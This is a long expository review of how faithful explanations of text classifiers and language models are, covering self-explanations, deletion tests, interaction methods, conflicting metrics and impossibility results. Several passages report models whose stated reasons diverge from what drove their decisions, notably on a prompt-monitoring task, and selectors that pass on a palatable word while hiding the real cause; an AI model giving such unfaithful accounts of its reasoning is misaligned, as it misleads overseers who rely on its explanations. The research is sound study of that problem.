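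*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares the top three factors that eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models cited for their decisions with those factors' measured effects. When the models recommended an advisor, they most often cited the factors that had the most influence. When they monitored prompts for risks, the category they cited most often did not have the strongest effect, whether measured by necessity or sufficiency. Checking the explanations only on the first task would therefore have led to too much trust in them on the second.

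Free-text explanations give a somewhat better picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure is

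gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so raising accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent gives a gain of 0.25. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. For between 5 and 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

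A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had made the same decision. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge, but part of the advantage might come from tone, since a hesitant explanation could reveal that a decision was close without identifying the feature that decided it.

### Training a model on the results of deletion

Doi and colleagues redacted words one at a time and used the most influential ones as training examples of good explanations. Scores rose in 15 of the 18 settings in the table. Training on the correct labels alone usually made little difference or lowered the scores, so the improvement did not come simply from more practice at the task.

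Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict how removing a hint would affect an answer. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the models whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it, and to what. The answer changed in about half of the cases, but before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. It got both parts right for 8.9 per cent of questions. After training, it got both right for 83.4 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way to predict Qwen3-8B's answers, reached 58.1 per cent.

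Li and colleagues argue that the copy did better because it had privileged access to its own workings. A simpler possible explanation is that the copy starts with the same knowledge as the original, so it can often predict what the original would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. That would still help someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered, but the copy would be simulating the decision rather than reporting how it was made.

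Like L2X, both methods use a single pass instead of many queries. The reply can have the same faults as the deletion tests that supplied the training examples, such as underrating redundant words.

### Querying the model instead

Anyone who can send a model enough queries can measure the effects of words directly instead of asking the model to explain itself. Teofili and colleagues compared the two approaches by masking the highest-ranked words or fields and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The models' own scores gave areas between 0.13 and 0.32. LEMON, a version of LIME for record pairs, and CERTA, which copies in values from other records until the answer changes, gave areas below 0.1.

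Like other deletion tests, this one favours methods that work by altering the input. It also measures how often answers are correct, so removing a word that caused a mistake can make an explanation look worse. The second problem affects both approaches and probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The larger problem is the amount of computation needed, particularly for long texts and combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately count "never" and "fails" as positive, but the praise comes from the two together. Testing every combination of up to d words among n takes on the order of n^d calculations, which limited earlier methods to about 20 words.

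SPEX fits a surrogate with a coefficient F(K) for each set of words K:

predicted score = Σ F(K) × (−1)^(number of words from K that are present)

For the invented review with "awful" and "terrible", the coefficients are 0.82 for the empty set, −0.145 for each word and −0.13 for the pair. With both words present, the prediction is 0.82 + 0.145 + 0.145 − 0.13 = 0.98. This matches the classifier's score exactly, as do the predictions for the other three versions. An additive surrogate cannot match all four. The pair's negative coefficient also shows that the words are redundant. If the classifier scored 0.98 only when both words were present and 0.40 otherwise, the pair's coefficient would be +0.145.

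A text of n words has 2^n such sets, but SPEX assumes that only a few have large coefficients. It chooses masks that add the coefficients together in groups, so that many groups contain only one large coefficient. It then shifts the masks. Each shift keeps or reverses the sign of a group's single large coefficient depending on which words are in its set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. This step comes from error-correcting codes.

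Kang and colleagues used SPEX on texts of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. On long inputs, its surrogate predicted the model's output on randomly masked texts up to 20 per cent better than methods that score words separately. The sentiment results come from DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, and the question-answering results from Llama 3.2 3B. A surrogate that predicts the output well on randomly masked texts may still explain the model's output on the complete text poorly.

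In one case study, the researchers applied SPEX to a larger commercial model, GPT-4o mini. A puzzle described a runaway trolley heading away from five people and asked whether it was true that "You should not pull the lever". The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. The researchers found with SPEX that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards that answer. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the classic puzzle, in which the trolley heads towards the people. Rewording the puzzle without those four words would have tested this.

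SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced that number about tenfold by using the fact that, in the models it examined, when a set of words matters, the smaller sets within it usually matter too. The method masks random words, records the scores, and fits a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It then extracts the coefficients from these trees, which learn nested combinations well. Its predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent better than those of a linear surrogate.

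Butler and colleagues still used many queries, between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a review of 256 words. Even at the lower figure, a model would have to process about a million words, counting masked ones, to explain one label. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), a later method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction scores directly from the fitted trees, whereas ProxySPEX first discards small coefficients, which on one dataset meant losing more than 48 per cent of them even at a very generous setting. All these methods need a numerical score for every masked text, which some commercial services don't provide.

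Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise called ELLMER that needs less computation. It collects self-explanations from three different prompts, keeps the features that appear most often, and runs LEMON or CERTA on those alone. With CERTA, the results were within 0.01 of the full method on average. The saving is up to tenfold according to the paper's abstract, and ten- to a hundredfold according to its results section. Because ELLMER tests only features that the model names, it may never test a planted hint that the model relies on but leaves out of its explanations.

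## When two tests of faithfulness rank explanations in opposite order

To decide which of two explanations is more faithful, researchers need a test that ranks them, and two tests can produce opposite rankings. Suppose a film review consists of the phrase "not only great", and a classifier gives these scores for "positive":

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "not only great" | 0.95 |
| "great" | 0.97 |
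| "only" | 0.55 |
| "not only" | 0.60 |
| "not great" | 0.15 |

The two tests rank the one-word rationales {great} and {only} in opposite order. Keeping just "great" gives a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.97 = −0.02, while keeping just "only" gives 0.40. Lower sufficiency is better, so this test strongly favors {great}. Removing "great" leaves "not only" and gives a comprehensiveness of 0.35, while removing "only" leaves "not great" and gives 0.80. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so this test strongly favors {only}.

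Both calculations are correct. "Great" is enough for a positive label by itself, and "only" stops "not" from reversing that label. The usual objection that deletion produces unfamiliar text doesn't explain the conflict, because "great" and "not great" are ordinary English. "Not only" is a fragment, but the comprehensiveness ranking would change only if it scored below 0.15.

Shanklin and colleagues define two tests as conflicting if, for some classifier score, some input and some pair of explanations, one test ranks the first explanation strictly higher and the other ranks the second strictly higher. A single case is enough, so tests that agree nearly all the time can still conflict under this definition.

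### Infidelity

Infidelity is a test for attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the word scores as predictions of how the classifier's score will change when someone alters the input. When the alterations are deletions of words, the formula is

infidelity = average of (sum of the deleted words' attribution scores − actual drop in the classifier's score)²

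where the average runs over a chosen collection of deletions. Lower is better.

An explanation's infidelity depends heavily on which deletions the collection contains. If "only great" scores 0.93, deleting one word at a time from "not only great" gives "not" an attribution of 0.02, "only" 0.80 and "great" 0.35. These attributions have an infidelity of 0 if the collection contains only single-word deletions. But they imply that deleting "not" and "only" together would lower the score by 0.82. Deleting both actually raises it by 0.02, which gives a squared error of 0.71.

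Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanations each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of alterations. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. The drop in the classifier's score when each feature is removed is best for single removals, and the Shapley value is best for removing groups of features with certain probabilities. LIME minimises nearly the same error when it fits its surrogate, except that the surrogate doesn't have to match the classifier's score on the full text. Infidelity measured on LIME-style deletions would therefore favour LIME.

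Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each conflict with the other two. Their example has four features and a score of 1 when all are present. Removing features 1 to 4 individually lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They measure infidelity on these single removals. They compare three attributions and use the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

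| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation ranks first on each test because features 3 and 4 matter little individually, but removing both lowers the score by 0.95. The conflict doesn't require a word like "not", because adding a feature never lowers the score in this example.

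The proof shows that such conflicts can happen but doesn't show that they are common. All three sufficiency values are also poor, since even the best rationale loses 0.65 of the score. Someone who wanted a sufficient rationale would reject all three instead of relying on their order.

### Comparisons, favourable responses and aggregation

To locate the source of such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break a test into three choices:

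- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- which response from the classifier counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number

Eight published tests can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. In their basic versions, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each use one altered input, so there is nothing to combine. The two tests differ in which words that input keeps and in whether a high score counts for or against the explanation.

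Infidelity can use many altered inputs and averages the squared errors. A related test, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features and correlates the drops in score with the sums of the attributions. LIME inflates all the contributions in a linear classifier by the same factor, which would count against it on infidelity but not on faithfulness correlation, because correlation ignores scale. Whether this inflation should count as an error depends on whether the reader uses the attributions to predict changes in the score or only to compare words.

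Tests can also differ in how they treat a rise in score. On sufficiency, the rationale {great} gets a better result because it scores higher than the full phrase. Another of the eight tests, the prediction gap on unimportant features, alters the features outside the explanation and penalises any change in the score, up or down. The hospital rationale that kept "chest pain" but dropped "denies" would therefore do well on sufficiency and badly on a test that penalises any change.

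The analysis doesn't cover tests that retrain the classifier, such as ROAR, because they change the model as well as its input.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the purpose of an explanation can settle these choices. They consider the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit. The models use financial records instead of documents, but the problem is still how to choose a short list of reasons for a decision that drew on many inputs.

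The notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe one method for selecting the reasons.

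Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their predicted log-odds of default among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the list that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation, so the three-part analysis applies to this method.

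They find good reasons to choose a reference profile close to the approval threshold. One example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Notices are also supposed to show applicants where they fell short, which means short of the threshold rather than of an ideal customer. The bank's method allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrated the method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input.

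The legal setting doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the applicant's credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

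Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also conflict on the same numbers. The four factors together add 9.5, and the table gives the drop from that total in each case.

| Reasons in the notice | Drop if both are replaced by reference values (comprehensiveness) | Drop if only these two remain (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Credit use and late payments | 7.0 | 6.5 |

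The explanation selecting credit use and late payments scores better on comprehensiveness, because replacing credit use removes its whole joint effect with the short history. The explanation selecting late payments and inquiries scores better on sufficiency, because credit use has no effect without the short history.

Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one separately. That ranking would give no credit to either of two factors that could each trigger a penalty alone, just as deleting one word at a time underrates "awful" and "terrible". The purpose of the notice is therefore an argument against the Shapley ranking, but it doesn't determine which ranking should replace it. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two parts of the test, the favourable response and the aggregation rule, for future work.

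So even with a statute, official guidance and a known purpose, the analysis narrows the choice of reference but leaves most of the test undecided. A developer who asks why a classifier labeled a film review negative has less guidance, but can at least decide what the explanation is for.

### Whether documents with the same explanation get the same label

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare different inputs instead of altered copies of one input. They propose two measures:

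- **Consistency** is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same label.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same label, even if its own explanation is different.

For example, if a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give the same label to other photographs with zebras, including one whose explanation mentions a baobab tree. ERASER also has a measure called sufficiency, but it works differently. If the explanation selects "great" from "not only great", ERASER uses the score of "great" alone, while Dasgupta and colleagues use the labels of real reviews that contain "great", some of which say "not great". Their version avoids artificial fragments but requires a collection of documents.

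One study tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews, using a linear classifier whose weights could be read. Anchors is an outside-in method that searches for a condition under which the classifier nearly always gives the same label.

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
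| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row arise because the estimate counts an explanation that occurs only once as a failure, and no review in the sample had an exact duplicate. By definition, highlighting every word should score 1 on both measures, because identical reviews get identical labels. The same counting rule probably also explains why the first word scored only 0.37 on consistency, when uninformative explanations for two equally common labels should score about 0.5. The estimates therefore depend partly on how often explanations repeat.

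Consistency cannot detect encoding. For example, a selector that shows "the" for every positive review and "a" for every negative one is perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency measure would detect the encoding, because "the" also occurs in negative reviews.

Attributions can be perfectly consistent for an equally uninformative reason. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP always is. Its base value and word scores add up to the classifier's output, so two documents with the same explanation must have the same output. An attribution that assigned the whole difference between the output and the base value to the first word of every document would also be perfectly consistent. LIME can be inconsistent because its surrogate's output need not match the classifier's.

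Even under a single test, the ranking can reverse when the data change. Dasgupta and colleagues used census records with income labels to create two populations with different shares of high earners. Of the four methods they compared, Anchors was the most consistent in one population (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885).

### How often tests and methods disagree

Practitioners need a reliable test because explanation methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of explanations for a model that predicted criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, participants were asked which one to trust, and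 in 86 per cent of answers they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

They also applied six methods to a neural network that sorted news texts by topic and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the positions held the same word. This measure is strict, since two lists with the same 11 words score 0 if one is shifted by a single place. Over all the words, LIME's ranking agreed moderately with those of the other methods, with rank correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

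Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the attribution methods make different assumptions. A test could still show which attribution better supports a particular claim about the classifier, but someone has to choose the test.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of a convolutional network's positive label for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Two tests ranked the explanations in exactly opposite order. One test was sufficiency, and the other measured the fraction of words that had to be removed, most important first, to change the label. LIME came last on sufficiency and first on the other test, while the method of deleting one word at a time did the reverse.

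One study compared six tests of faithfulness by measuring how often each ranked an explanation from a real method above random word scores, using 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two classifiers. Comprehensiveness did best, ranking the real explanation higher 76.7 per cent of the time for BERT and 75.5 per cent for the convolutional network. Sufficiency followed with 73.6 and 75.1 per cent. Both needed at most five runs of the classifier, while two tests based on correlation needed an average of 87.

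A test that checks only whether removing the top word changes the label scored 8.1 and 10.5 per cent. The scores are low because removing one word seldom changes a label, so most pairs tied, and a tie counted as a failure. They don't mean that the test tended to rank random explanations higher.

Because nobody knows which explanation is correct, Chan and colleagues assume that a real method is very likely to be more faithful than random scores. But one of their methods is the averaged gradient, which did poorly on planted shortcuts. Even a perfect test would not consistently rank such explanations above random ones, so scores below 100 per cent are partly due to the methods. More importantly, two tests can both be good at rejecting random explanations and still rank LIME and word deletion in opposite order, which was the original problem.

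Tests agree much more when researchers average over many inputs. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that process scanned documents such as letters, forms and receipts. Sufficiency correlated strongly with several deletion tests across eight datasets and four models. Part of this agreement may arise because the tests generally removed information in the same way as each other and as the methods they evaluated. Averages can also hide reversals on individual documents, and people usually want an explanation of one decision.

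Tests of faithfulness also disagree about explanations that language models write in sentences. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two such tests gave opposite verdicts on an average of 48 per cent of examples from a set of commonsense questions, across four models, which is close to the 50 per cent of the time that two coin tosses would disagree.

### One property measured badly, or several properties

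If all these tests are imperfect measures of one property, researchers should improve them, discard the worst and perhaps average the rest. But if the tests measure different properties, an average has no clear meaning, and better measurement won't resolve the conflicts.

Some of the disagreement is due to bad measurement. In the study of scanned documents, infidelity did not correlate with any other faithfulness test, but almost every explanation method also got nearly the same infidelity score. Saifullah and colleagues concluded that infidelity was unsuitable in that setting. They measured it by adding noise to the inputs, so the result doesn't show that infidelity based on deleting words would fail too. The test that removes only the top word similarly can't separate most pairs of explanations.

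But bad measurement can't explain why the tests conflict over "not only great", because all the scores there are known exactly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests differ mainly because they check different claims, since requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify what it should claim. Their argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it tells us less about whether researchers share one idea of faithfulness, because their framework admits only tests based on the model's scores for different inputs. A researcher who thinks an explanation must match the network's internal computation would reject that standard, and the eight tests Shanklin and colleagues analysed could not reveal this disagreement.

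The difference also appears to matter in practice. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) examined six classifiers trained to detect hate speech or abuse, and scored separately how necessary and how sufficient a word was for the label. In five of the six, "Muslims" had high sufficiency and "women" had much lower. Higher sufficiency went with more errors on harmless sentences that mention such groups. Necessity was related to a different kind of error, as the classifier with the highest necessity scores made the fewest mistakes on abuse that was not directed at a protected group. Six classifiers are a small sample, but if necessity and sufficiency were two noisy measures of the same property, they would probably not track different errors.

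A developer worried about false alarms on harmless posts should therefore look at sufficiency separately, because averaging it with necessity would make the warning harder to see. Combining the two scores also hides a difference in the invented review. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives nearly equal scores of 0.37 for "great" and 0.40 for "only", even though one word clearly supports the label better alone and removing the other clearly changes the prediction more.

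## Can faithfulness be guaranteed, from outside or by design?

Conflicting tests would matter less if some explanation method were proven to give faithful results. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no separate explanation of a black box can have perfect fidelity. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. If the second model matched the black box completely, people could use it instead. So as long as they still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which ones, people have no good reason to trust it in the rest.

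Matching a classifier's outputs doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. L2X's selector can make the same kind of mistake by picking a director's name that the classifier ignores.

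Such an imitation works only for people whose race fits the pattern in the data. If an analyst changed only the race in one person's file, the imitation's prediction would change and the original's would not. Queries with altered inputs can therefore expose this mistake, which is an argument for outside-in methods that use such queries.

Rudin's main argument is also about models that could replace the black box everywhere, but LIME's surrogate only has to match the classifier on altered versions of one document. It could match perfectly there if it also had coefficients for pairs of words, as SPEX's surrogate does. People would still need the classifier, because the surrogate can't label any other document.

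For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would replace black-box models with models that people can read. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But the claim that simple models are as accurate applies mainly to tables of meaningful measurements, and is less convincing for text, where the effect of one word depends on the words around it.

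### When a simplification is good enough

Many scientific models are false but useful. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between gas particles, but at low pressure and high temperature these hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Fleisher defended methods such as LIME in 2022 as simplifications of this kind. A linear surrogate misdescribes how a neural network works, but it is simple, separates the features that made a difference from those that didn't, and focuses on the pattern the user cares about. On this view, Rudin is right that the explanation is wrong somewhere, but people can still learn from it why the classifier made its decision.

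Sullivan replies that Fleisher describes what these methods aim for without showing that they achieve it. A simplification can also distort what people want to know. In 2021, a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computation, but it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

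One of the tests that Sullivan proposes, called elimination, suits word selection well. If an explanation leaves out certain words as irrelevant, removing any of them, in any combination, should leave the decision unchanged:

label(x without Y) = label(x), for every set Y of unselected words

Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested this. Checking whether the classifier keeps its label on the rationale alone tests the removal of only one set of unselected words, the full set. When ten words are selected from a 231-word review, the other 221 words can form about 3 × 10^66 sets.

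The phrase "not only great" shows how much stricter the rule is. The rationale {great} alone keeps the positive label, but it fails elimination because removing "only" leaves "not great", which scores 0.15. {only} passes because "only great", "not only" and "only" score 0.93, 0.60 and 0.55, all still positive. The rule therefore treats "great" as irrelevant even though removing it lowers the score by 0.35, whereas a rule based on scores instead of labels would treat it as relevant.

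The set {awful} also passes, which makes "terrible" irrelevant in the invented review, but only while "awful" stays in the text. The gas law also holds only under certain conditions, but physicists know what they are. A reader who sees only the word "awful" doesn't know the condition that applies here, and may expect the label to change if that word is removed. Fleisher's defence therefore covers a word list only if its users know which changes to the text the list allows them to ignore.

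Outside-in methods also can't guarantee a faithful explanation when a developer wants to mislead them. Slack and colleagues, whom Sullivan cites, made LIME and SHAP explanations hide the most important feature. A classifier can respond differently to ordinary texts and to texts with words removed, and a method that relies on the altered texts will then describe the wrong behaviour.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

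Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer some common questions about a model. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a chosen set of baseline inputs.
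- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients.

The theorem also requires a flexible class of models, in which any behaviour near the input can occur with many different behaviours further away. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition. The features must vary continuously, and some baseline inputs must lie outside the region the user is asking about.

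A spam filter whose only feature is the share of capital letters is enough to show the problem. Suppose half the letters in a message are capitals, and the baseline message has none.

| Share of capitals | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 50% (the message) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for both filters. But using slightly more capitals would raise filter A's score and lower filter B's, and someone who sees only the 0.40 can't tell which will happen. If a filter scored 0.60 at both 0 and 50 per cent, the feature's attribution would be zero, even if the score changed sharply around 50 per cent.

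"No better than random guessing" refers here to a user who looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours near the input, such as a rising or a falling score. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the user is right in each case, each time for the least favourable model, and prove that the two rates cannot add up to more than 1. A coin toss already reaches that limit with 0.5 and 0.5, as does always answering "rising", with 1 and 0. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee across all models in the class, but it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on the classifiers people actually train.

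To see what happens in practice, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method did about as well as guessing.

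Word explanations usually treat a word as either present or absent, so there is no such thing as a slightly larger "awful". Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to features with more than a few possible values, which two values are not. But a similar ambiguity exists for words. These three classifiers all give "awful" and "terrible" the same SHAP scores:

| How the words combine | Neither | One | Both | SHAP score of each word | Drop when one is removed |
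|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Effects add up | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Both are needed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

A reader can't tell from the 0.29 what deleting "awful" would do. A score for the pair would be more useful, because removing both words lowers the classifier's score by 0.58 in all three cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can succeed.

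*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, relies on the fact that equally good models can use different features. If one trained classifier relies more on "awful" and another more on "terrible", a faithful ranking must differ between them. This makes it hard to rank which words matter for sentiment in general, but it doesn't prevent a faithful explanation of one fixed classifier, which should describe only that classifier.

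### Questions that queries can settle

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. A single query with text that is 60 per cent capitals distinguishes filter A from filter B.

They also calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The procedure tries n random values near the original and reports sensitivity if any of them changes the output by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and its guaranteed chance of detecting real sensitivity is

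1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)^n

where δ is how far the feature may move and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92 per cent chance for one feature. For ten features that can all change together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90 per cent, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

Questions about particular deletions are easier to answer. Checking whether a review keeps its label without "awful" takes one query. Checking every pair of words in a 231-word review would take 26,565. Checking all the larger combinations is infeasible, so ruling out every interaction in a long text requires some knowledge of how the classifier was built.

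### Classifiers that see only the selected words

A developer who controls the classifier can get a different kind of guarantee by restricting its input. In a select-then-predict system, a selector reads the document and chooses some words, and a predictor assigns the label from those words alone. Lei and colleagues proposed a version in 2016 that trains the two networks together. Its predictor makes the actual decision, unlike L2X's predictor, which is only a training aid.

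*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) introduces FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately. Any method that scores words by importance, such as attention or gradients, can choose the passages, and the predictor learns only from those. The paper calls this "faithful by construction" because the predictor has no other text to use, so the importance scores themselves don't have to be faithful.

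This guarantee covers only part of the system. Editing an unselected word cannot change the label if the selection stays the same, but the edit may change the selection, and with it the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give an invented example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, more so than "disappointed", and the selector has learned to imitate the words people highlight. The selector may classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, since people would find that reason more acceptable. The predictor then labels the review negative based on the one word it receives, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would have changed the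 label.

A reader would probably conclude that the system gave too much weight to one word of mild criticism. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people attach a story to a highlight, and that the highlight is useful only if the system fits that story. People may take the highlight as a summary, chosen before any decision and containing everything the decision needed, or as evidence for a decision the system had already made. A select-then-predict system doesn't guarantee that either story is true, because the selector can make a hidden decision before it chooses the words.

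The difference matters to someone who wants to challenge a decision. In another example, a long, mixed review of a book holder gets a positive label. If the highlight is only "nice", nobody can tell whether the product's sturdiness influenced the selector's choice of that word. A longer highlight that covers the main praise and complaints looks more like a summary, but that doesn't prove the selector chose it by summarizing the review.

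Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether selectors encode the label in the pattern of selected positions. For IMDB reviews, a new network that saw only this pattern predicted the system's label 69.1 per cent of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2 per cent for FRESH, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This suggests that training the selector and predictor separately, as FRESH does, reduces this encoding. The test doesn't show that either method's predictor used the pattern.

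These systems also make more mistakes than similar classifiers that read the whole text. Lei and colleagues' method made 7 to 160 per cent more errors across nine datasets, and FRESH made 0 to 90 per cent more on eight of them. The network designs varied, so these figures don't show which method is better.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a method they call predict-select-verify. The classifier first labels the full text, then a selector picks words, and the classifier must give those words alone the same label. This doesn't reduce accuracy, since the label comes from the full text, and it guarantees that the selected words can support the label.

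That is a weak guarantee. Vo and colleagues found ten words that supported either label in nearly every film review. In the Iran example, the classifier might label the full review negative because of "Iran" and also label "disappointed" negative by itself. Selecting "disappointed" would then pass, but the reader wouldn't learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a highlight need not include all the evidence the classifier used, so showing it is honest only if readers know this.

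### Training a model so that its explanations can be checked

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that neither explaining black boxes nor designing readable models has worked well. The faithfulness of post-hoc explanations varies with the task and the model. Models designed to be readable often contain parts that are not. For example, attention weights show how a network combines its internal representations, but each representation may already mix information from several words.

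They do not want to give up on explanations, because fairness measures detect only the biases that somebody thought to look for. One employer's software rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they didn't mention floor-buffing. Nobody would have listed that as an attribute to monitor, but a faithful word explanation could reveal it.

Madsen and colleagues describe three alternatives: models designed so that faithfulness is easy to measure, models optimised to make their explanations faithful, and models that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Training a classifier on masked text is an example of the first, and language models' self-explanations are an example of the third.

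The company Guide Labs applied the idea of training for explanation to a whole language model, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. "Agreement" means that its scores predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or internal values:

|actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

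where ξ is the largest error they allow. "Validity" means that the model was trained to handle changes of that kind. The output here is the model's raw score for a word it might produce, before it converts the scores into probabilities.

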